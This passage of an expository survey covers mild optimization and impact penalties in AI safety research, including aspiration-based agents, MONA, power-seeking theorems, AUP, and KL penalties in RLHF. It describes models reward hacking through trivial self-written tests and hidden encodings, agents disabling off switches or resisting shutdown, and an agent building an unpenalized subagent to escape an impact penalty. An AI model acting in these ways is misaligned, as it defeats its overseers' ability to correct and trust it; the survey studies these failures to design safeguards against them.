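Mild optimization therefore has to cover the agent's choice of successors and its changes to itself, as well as its ordinary actions. It is hard to write a rule that does this. A ban on using anything that maximizes would rule out a route planner, and a narrower ban needs a definition of a dangerous maximizer. A quantilizer's limit also applies to building a maximizer. But Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, accepts that a quantilizer might create one and suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected, which would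 make the dampener depend on a harm penalty.

### Passing a target down from step to step

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that do not maximize. Its agents have an "aspiration", a target value or range for the expected outcome. A satisficer accepts anything at or above its threshold, but a target range can also have an upper limit. An upper limit is useful for quantities such as global temperature, where more is not always better.

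A target alone does not make an agent moderate. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) describes an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate. The agent could hit the target temperature on average by tossing a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and runaway warming. The project's algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by giving each step its own target.

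The post illustrates this with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The robot first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows:

| First action | Lowest average | Highest average |
| --- | --- | --- |
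| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples. The robot can meet it by taking the bus:

1. The target lies within the bus's range of 2 to 4, a quarter of the way up.
2. If the bus arrives in time, the robot sets its new target a quarter of the way up the market's range of 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If the bus is late, the new target is 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.
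3. At the market, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4, for an average of 3.75.

The robot could instead combine walking with staying at home. Walking yields at least 3 apples, so the robot walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home, which also averages 2.5 apples. A maximizer would always walk and buy six apples, and a satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 could do the same.

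The post proves that the method meets any achievable target on average, provided the robot's model of the world is correct. If the bus actually has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the bus plan averages 1.875 apples. The proof also assumes a finite task in which no situation can recur.

If the target is a range, the robot passes down both ends. A range of 2 to 3 apples becomes 3 to 4.5 at the market, so always buying one pack would be acceptable. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each.

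### Using the remaining freedom for safety

An agent that maximizes a score usually has one or very few best policies, but many policies can meet a target, so an agent with a target can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep results predictable, avoid unnecessary side effects, or stay close to a default policy learned from humans. They also propose a criterion called "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. An agent that avoids situations with high disordering potential has less opportunity to do damage later.

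An agent that minimized these criteria at full strength could exploit them like any harm penalty, so Dima and colleagues recommend using them only to shift probabilities:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × risk score)

A higher β makes the agent more selective. At β = 1, an action with a risk score of 0 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a score of 1, so a mistaken risk score affects the agent's behaviour but doesn't determine it.

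Simple safety criteria can produce the extreme actions they are meant to prevent. *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* (Heitzig, 2024) describes a robot that needs 14 apples within a week and can pick at most six a day. A rule against extreme targets makes it pick six on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. A rule against extreme daily amounts makes it pick none for four days, then two, six and six. Both rules fail because the robot applies them only one step ahead.

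The approach is also far from how developers build most current agents. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) requires a hand-written decision procedure separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out an agent that consists of a single large neural network. The project does not cover rules against causing other agents to maximize, so Armstrong's problem remains open.

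### Optimizing only as far as the goal estimate is reliable

Gillen proposes setting the amount of optimization by how reliable the agent's estimate of its goal is. The agent starts with a base policy, such as a model of human behaviour, and a learned estimate that assigns probabilities to the possible true values of each plan. The designers test this estimate on ordinary plans that they held back from training. The error on a plan is large when the estimate gave a low probability to the plan's true value. The test gives an upper limit, B, on the average error.

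If the agent makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, its average error satisfies:

average error + C ≤ (B + C)/q

C is a constant that keeps the quantities in the inequality from being negative. The proof is the same as for the quantilizer's limit on expected cost, with error in place of cost. The agent then considers every possible true objective within this limit and chooses the policy whose average value is highest in the worst case.

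Suppose B + C is 0.2. At q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2. If better data about what the designers want reduce B + C to 0.1, the agent can optimize harder, lowering q to 0.05, and the limit stays at 2.

The best policy is not always a quantilizer. A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring plans, but if the estimate is too uncertain for those plans, the best policy avoids them as well as the lowest-scoring ones.

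Gillen demonstrated the idea on small artificial examples with an invented error limit. To run the test in practice, designers would need to know the true value of enough ordinary plans, and the result would not hold if the tested plans were unlike those the base policy produces in use. A reader objects that developers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly more, and may notice the danger only after crossing a threshold. Gillen replies that a setting derived from evidence may be less tempting to change than one chosen by hand, but agrees that the temptation would remain.

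### Shortening the planning horizon

Google DeepMind doubts that weaker optimization in general is worth the lost performance, but some of its researchers have proposed limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), targets multi-step cheating, in which an early action is useful only because it sets up a later one.

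Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can tell that each step is useful.

The main coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short Python problems. Each problem had two steps:

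1. The model wrote ten test cases for the problem. A second language model scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Writing fewer than ten incurred a small penalty.
2. The model wrote a program, which scored from 0 to 1 according to how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code.

The model could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests, such as ten cases with the same answer, and then a program that always returned that answer. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the first step received credit for the second step's score.

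Ordinary training produced the cheat. The programs scored highly on the model's own tests but poorly on high-quality tests not used in training. MONA's programs scored lower on the training reward but higher on the high-quality tests.

Suppose varied tests score 0.9 and lead to a program that scores 0.6, while trivial tests score 0.85 and lead to a program that scores 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests, 1.85 to 1.5. MONA uses only the first score when rewarding the first step, so it favours the varied tests, 0.9 to 0.85. But if the judge had given the trivial tests 0.95, MONA would have favoured them too. MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards but does not correct a bad reward for a single step. It would not prevent the agent from writing a program in the second step that simply lists the expected answers to the tests.

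Farquhar and colleagues partly contrived the experiment to produce cheating. They told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. *MONA three month later* (2025), a follow-up post, reports that in early versions of the task the model rarely tried to cheat and both methods produced safe behaviour. The results show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, but not how often that incentive matters in practice.

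Another experiment shows how the protection can fail. A model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject them from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model learned to hide nationality in its wording under ordinary training but not under MONA. But when the researchers based the overseer's approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made from it, the model hid nationality in its wording again. For the protection to work, the overseer must judge whether a step seems sensible rather than whether it leads to a high score.

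Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In a small simulated world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. But when the overseer's judgements were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, and some settings gave good performance without cheating.

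### Modest goals and the off switch

An agent with a modest goal may still conflict with people who could switch it off. Suppose a robot could deliver 100 parcels but has a 1% chance of being switched off before it starts, so its expected total is 99. A maximizer gains by preventing the shutdown, and so does an agent that maximizes its chance of delivering at least 90. A satisficer that needs an expected total of only 90 already meets its threshold, so it has no need to interfere.

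This reassurance depends on the target being easy to reach. If people object to the deliveries and have a 50% chance of stopping them, the robot expects to deliver only 50 parcels. It must then resist, persuade the people, or miss its target. An upper limit on the target does not help, because a robot could disable its off switch and still deliver exactly 90 parcels.

Designers could have the agent refuse tasks that conflict with other people's aims, or have it choose, among the plans that meet its target, one that gives it little power. Both address the conflict directly, but designers would need a way to recognize such conflicts or measure power, which setting a modest target does not provide.

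### When mild optimizers still tend to seek power

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli give a more general reason for concern in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. An agent is "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Seeking power here means keeping options open. Staying active usually leaves more outcomes open than being switched off, so it is the better choice for more goals.

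One of their examples uses the video game Pac-Man. The character can die immediately, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. A maximizer takes the best outcome. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 can choose with equal probability between the two that qualify:

| Utility of dying | Number of goals | Maximizer dies | Satisficer dies |
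| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Both agents survive two thirds of the time, averaged over the six goals. An agent that chose an outcome at random would do the same. Satisficing makes the agent less extreme for any particular goal, but does not change its overall tendency to survive.

The general theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B. If each goal that makes the agent favour A can have its utilities reassigned in n ways that make the agent favour B, and these reassigned goals are all different, then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A. The result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, including satisficers that choose evenly among good-enough outcomes and quantilizers whose base policy gives every outcome equal probability.

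The theorem has important conditions:

- The reassigned goals must be among those the agent could have. Designers choose goals deliberately, so a tendency across most possible goals does not show what one particular agent will do.
- Changing the goal must redirect the agent between final outcomes. Redirecting it between immediate actions is not enough to show that it seeks power.
- The agent must be capable of reaching the outcomes. An early game-playing system called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could redirect it to the other rooms.

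The theorem need not apply to a quantilizer whose base policy strongly favours the smaller set. Suppose the base policy in the Pac-Man example dies 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer reaches each fruit at most 10% of the time, so it dies at least 80% of the time however utilities are assigned to the outcomes. At q = 0.01, it can choose either fruit every time, and the tendency to survive returns.

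Gillen similarly answers Turner's criticism of quantilizers by proposing a base policy that imitates humans. If human workers almost never resist being sent home, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely resist being switched off. But people also seek money, influence and job security, and an agent that imitates them starts with some of those habits.

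## Impact penalties: charging the agent for changing the world

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for any change it makes to the world, so designers don't have to list everything it shouldn't harm. They still have to define "change", and because the penalty doesn't limit how hard the agent optimizes, the agent will search for ways around their definition.

### An AI that leaves the world as it was

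Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with goals that sound harmless, such as filtering spam from one account or curing one person's cancer. A powerful AI could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer by killing the patient. Designers could add safety clauses to the goal, but they would need more and more of them as the AI became more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose one general clause instead:

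U = u − μ · R

Here u is the task score, R is the impact penalty, and μ is the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. The penalty has no limit, so success at the task can never outweigh unlimited disruption.

The hard part is defining R, since every action changes something. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the apricots in it sway the vote that decides a very close election. They do not want this to count as high impact, because any small event could have swung the vote and nobody could have predicted which way. They therefore define R in terms of probabilities, as a measure of how much the likely future depends on whether the AI ever started running.

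One version, which they call "twenty billion questions", describes the world by an enormous number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

R = max over V of | P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off) |

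The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. The AI estimates its own effect on them, so nobody has to measure them. The penalty therefore depends on the AI's predictions, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if the AI modifies the part of itself that makes those predictions.

An AI with no impact would be useless, so "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also proposes ways to let some impact through. One is to exempt the AI's messages from the penalty, but a message could still be dangerous. Another uses two AIs to aim a laser at an incoming asteroid. Each AI calculates one coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and their coordinates together aim the laser correctly and deflect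 the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

These ideas were meant for an AI far more advanced than any that existed in 2017, and they were not ready to program. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the problem more manageable by splitting the penalty into parts. At each step, the agent receives:

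task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

Designers choose the baseline, the deviation measure d, and the weight λ. There are three common baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

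The choice matters even in a very simple world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall that will break it. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the vase breaks on step 4 if the agent does nothing. The agent takes the vase off the belt on step 1, and can then either leave it alone or put it back on the belt, where it breaks on step 6. The agent loses 5 points for every step on which the vase's condition, intact or broken, differs from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the agent instead loses 5 points once for each action that changes whether the vase will break.

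| Baseline | Total if the agent leaves the vase alone | Total if it puts the vase back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 50 | −25 |
| Inaction | −35 | 40 |
| Stepwise inaction | 45 | 40 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its reward and then destroys the vase it has just saved, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Without the agent, the vase would have been broken from step 4, so the agent is penalized for each of the 17 steps on which the vase survives.

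The starting state works well as a baseline here but fails in another of their gridworlds, where a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But if the person eats the sushi, the world will no longer match its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. This is interference, where the agent blocks a change that somebody else is making. With either inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent leaves the dish alone.

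*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt breaks nothing at first, and by the time the vase falls, it is on the belt in the comparison world too. To catch such effects, the agent has to compare two simulated futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts with its action and the other with doing nothing, and in both the agent does nothing afterwards.

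### How to measure a change

Deviation can be measured by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, but this measure reaches its maximum once getting back is impossible. The agent would then be penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the best achievable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of at most 1. It is zero if the trip is impossible. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states y:

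d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of states. The stepwise version replaces each reachability with its weighted average along the inaction rollout from that state:

R̄(s; y) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · R(sₖ; y)

where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, and γ is below 1.

In a room with several vases and no discounting, breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking three gives 0.875. The measure rises with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before. If a robot has already broken five, breaking a sixth would add only 1/64. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could correct this but would require someone to supply the weights.

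Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total score it could still get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

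If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 when the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase reduces the second to 1, the change is 5/20 of their total value. At λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.17, so a shortcut that breaks the vase is not worth taking if it gains less than that.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that serious damage gets in the way of most goals, probably including the designers' true objective. A factory robot that wrecks a machine can no longer make any of the machine's products, including whichever one the designers turn out to want. If the robot protects its ability to pursue many goals, the designers can correct its instructions later.

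AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable robot could serve the true objective better. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, since doing so preserves abilities it would have lost in a shutdown.

### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to do its task without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, offsetting or interfering. Except for the agent with no penalty, the agents in this table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world:

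| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
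| AUP, full version | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each failure follows from a particular design choice. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error disabled the off switch, because it compared only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

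As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. This is good evidence that, at least in worlds this small, an agent that is better able to achieve one goal tends to be better able to achieve others.

Krakovna and colleagues scored their agents from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but one penalized using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one penalized using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. In both worlds, a badly chosen penalty caused harm that the unpenalized agent mostly avoided. In a third world, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, the unpenalized agent scored 0. Agents penalized using relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1 with every baseline,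 while those penalized only for losing the ability to get back to the baseline scored 0.

These results overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never observed. Designers who could score agents on those preferences would hardly need an impact penalty.

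### SafeLife

The next tests, now mostly of historical interest, used a much larger world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells for points. Green patterns unrelated to its task are easy to wreck, and ordinary agents wrecked them on a large scale.

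Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. Their agent learned in stages:

1. It moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it observed into a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary goal, and the agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue it.
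3. It trained on the task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern added about 4 to the score. The comparison agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
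| --- | --- | --- |
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This agent did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three static tasks, but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. It was penalized for changes it had not made, as in the sushi world.

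These results are encouraging because AUP needed no information about green cells. But the agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, and some of the findings are hard to explain. One auxiliary goal worked well, while four or eight worked worse, the reverse of what the gridworlds suggested. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. It became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

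### Building a subagent to escape the charge

AUP penalizes an agent for changes in what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong shows in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a subagent (another robot) to do the work.

In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent gets its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the agent's ability to do so stands for its power. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape as follows:

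1. It assembles a subagent from parts lying nearby. It could still walk to the red button just as quickly, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then pursue the blue button by any means. During those two turns, the subagent cannot help or hinder a walk to the red button, so the agent again pays nothing.
3. It activates the subagent and does nothing from then on. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, and these are now the same, so the charge is zero forever.

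The subagent has no penalty of its own and can gain as much power as it likes.

Rollouts help only partly. If they simulate the agent following some fixed policy, the agent can program the subagent to protect the agent's access to the red button while the agent follows that policy, and to do anything otherwise. The agent then departs from the policy, so the subagent can do anything. This trick fails if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the agent is following that policy whenever it is idle. The subagent must then keep protecting the agent's access to the red button, but can otherwise do as it likes.

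The ordinary inaction baseline removes the reward for standing idle but brings back offsetting, and the agent can still use a subagent to get around part of the penalty. If the agent is penalized for being closer to the red button than it was at the start, it must take a long detour to reach the blue button. A subagent can walk straight past the red button, since the agent itself is still at the start. The subagent must not press the red button, because the penalty would increase if this changed whether the agent could still get the auxiliary reward. The penalty therefore restricts only pressing the red button, which is weaker than the intended restriction on being able to press it.

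The agent must also give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed every order, the agent could have the red button pressed at once, which would count as an increase in its own power. Under a penalty for losing power, the agent may instead need the subagent to obey. AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the agent has to find a balance, and each additional auxiliary goal makes this harder. Armstrong still expects a capable agent to manage it, since a human has already worked out how to do it in simple cases.

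Designers would have to define a subagent before the penalty could include the power of subagents. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button could do the same job as a subagent, and it makes no sense to ask where else the boulder could have chosen to roll. The agent may not need a helper either. If it disabled its own ability to turn, it could walk past the red button without ever being able to press it.

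AUP has no equivalent of a quantilizer's limit on rare actions. Turner (2022) acknowledges that his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the AUP work, does not offer a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

### When doing nothing is a poor guide

Other problems arise even if the agent doesn't try to evade the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is often dangerous. An AI that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably crash it. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if the penalty is measured against doing nothing, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers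 would need a new one for each kind of task.

Some offsetting is also desirable. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove that penalty. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the robot could even be penalized again for saving the vase. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a map of cause and effect to protect the results of the task while letting the robot undo everything else. This requires having such a map, and the task must have a clear end point, which many tasks lack.

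Chaotic environments also cause difficulty. If a single step can eventually change the weather, an agent that predicts well will find that every action has a large impact, and better prediction makes this worse. The agent then does nothing, unless designers weight the penalty so lightly that it no longer prevents real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. This should help, because random disturbances would blur both sides of the comparison, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

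The size of a change is also a poor measure of whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ does not help, since it only makes the plant run more or less. Designers have to specify which waste is harmful, so they end up doing much of the work that an impact penalty was supposed to save.

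*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes this approach. Its agent imagines the consequences of an action, compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline, and incurs a penalty only for negative effects. This avoids penalizing improvements, but the off-switch tests show why penalizing only losses can be risky.

### Setting the weight without doing damage first

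The natural way to choose the penalty's weight is to start high, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose, for example, that a useful plan scores 10 on the task and has an impact of 4, while a dangerous plan scores 30 and has an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing only when the weight is below 2.5, but the dangerous plan already beats it at any weight below 3. As designers lower the weight, the agent switches from doing nothing to the dangerous plan, and no weight makes it choose the useful one. If the dangerous plan had an impact of 20, the agent would choose the useful plan at any weight between 1.25 and 2.5. Designers cannot tell which case they are in without knowing the plans and their impacts.

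Turner and colleagues had a rough guide for choosing λ in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction in the AUP formula was 1 and the agent's net reward for success was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ until the agent behaved effectively. Lindner and colleagues consider this insufficient in general, because any fixed step size might skip the safe range.

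Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is in use. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but scores from a group of overseers, such as weaker language models, can replace the auxiliary goals. The agent pays for the difference between each overseer's score for its action and for a cautious default action. After each step, the weight changes according to the harm observed:

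new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α (alpha) is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η (eta) sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels 19 safe steps, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near 1 in 20 steps.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the default action, and λ₀ is the starting weight, the average loss after n steps is at most:

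α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and the settings above, this allows an average loss of 16% over the first 100 steps and 6.1% over the first 1,000. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that someone observes the loss after every step. Noisy or delayed observations loosen the limit.

They compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. These are the results of 70 steps in each season:

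| Method | Summer harm | Winter harm | Cells visited in winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weight | 88 | 19 | 19 |
| Adjusted weight | 61 | 55 | 36 |

The adjusted agent matched its caution to the risk better, taking more care when the danger was high and exploring more when it was low, but it did slightly more harm over the two seasons, 116 against 107. The table is only an illustration because it uses one run per season and one fixed weight.

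Tests on text adventure games used language models as both agent and overseers. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent with no penalty had an ethical violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. A target of 10% lowered the rate to 10.9% and the reward to 49. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter. The overseers scored actions for specific faults such as harm and dishonesty, so this was closer to a penalty for named harms than to a general penalty for changing the world.

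The method finds a suitable weight by observing violations, so some must happen first. A high starting weight prevents most early violations, but if the target is above zero, the weight then falls with every safe step until violations begin. Overman and Bayati accept that this makes the method a poor fit for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend separate checks on individual actions for those.

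## Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its starting point

Researchers have mostly used impact penalties in small simulated worlds, but developers routinely use one kind of dampening when training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

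The reward model is a proxy that is reliable mainly for answers like those people compared, so developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers have tried many other ways of restraining this training and dropped them from later models, but they have kept the KL penalty.

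### What the penalty does to each answer

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the penalty. The best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the model loses its variety. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the model instead solves this problem:

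maximize the average of r(x) under π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β (beta) is the price per nat of divergence. The solution has a simple form:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

The base model's probability for each answer is multiplied by exp(r/β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A lower β gives the evidence more weight.

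Suppose a model can give an ordinary answer, a good one, or a flattering but false one that the reward model overrates:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 76% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Good | 1 | 9.9% | 23% | 36% | 3% |
| Flattering but false | 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 96% |

As β falls, the good answer first becomes more common, and then the false one replaces it. The penalty discourages making any rare answer more likely, whether or not it is harmful, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

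### Reward over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked how the large model scored the answers, treating its score as the true objective.

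The true score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the true score:

- best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak comes at 2 nats, the benefit is gone by 8 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

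Larger reward models and more comparison data delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimize more, and its true score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller model's.

At any given divergence, models trained with the KL penalty had no better true scores than models trained without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe limit on divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

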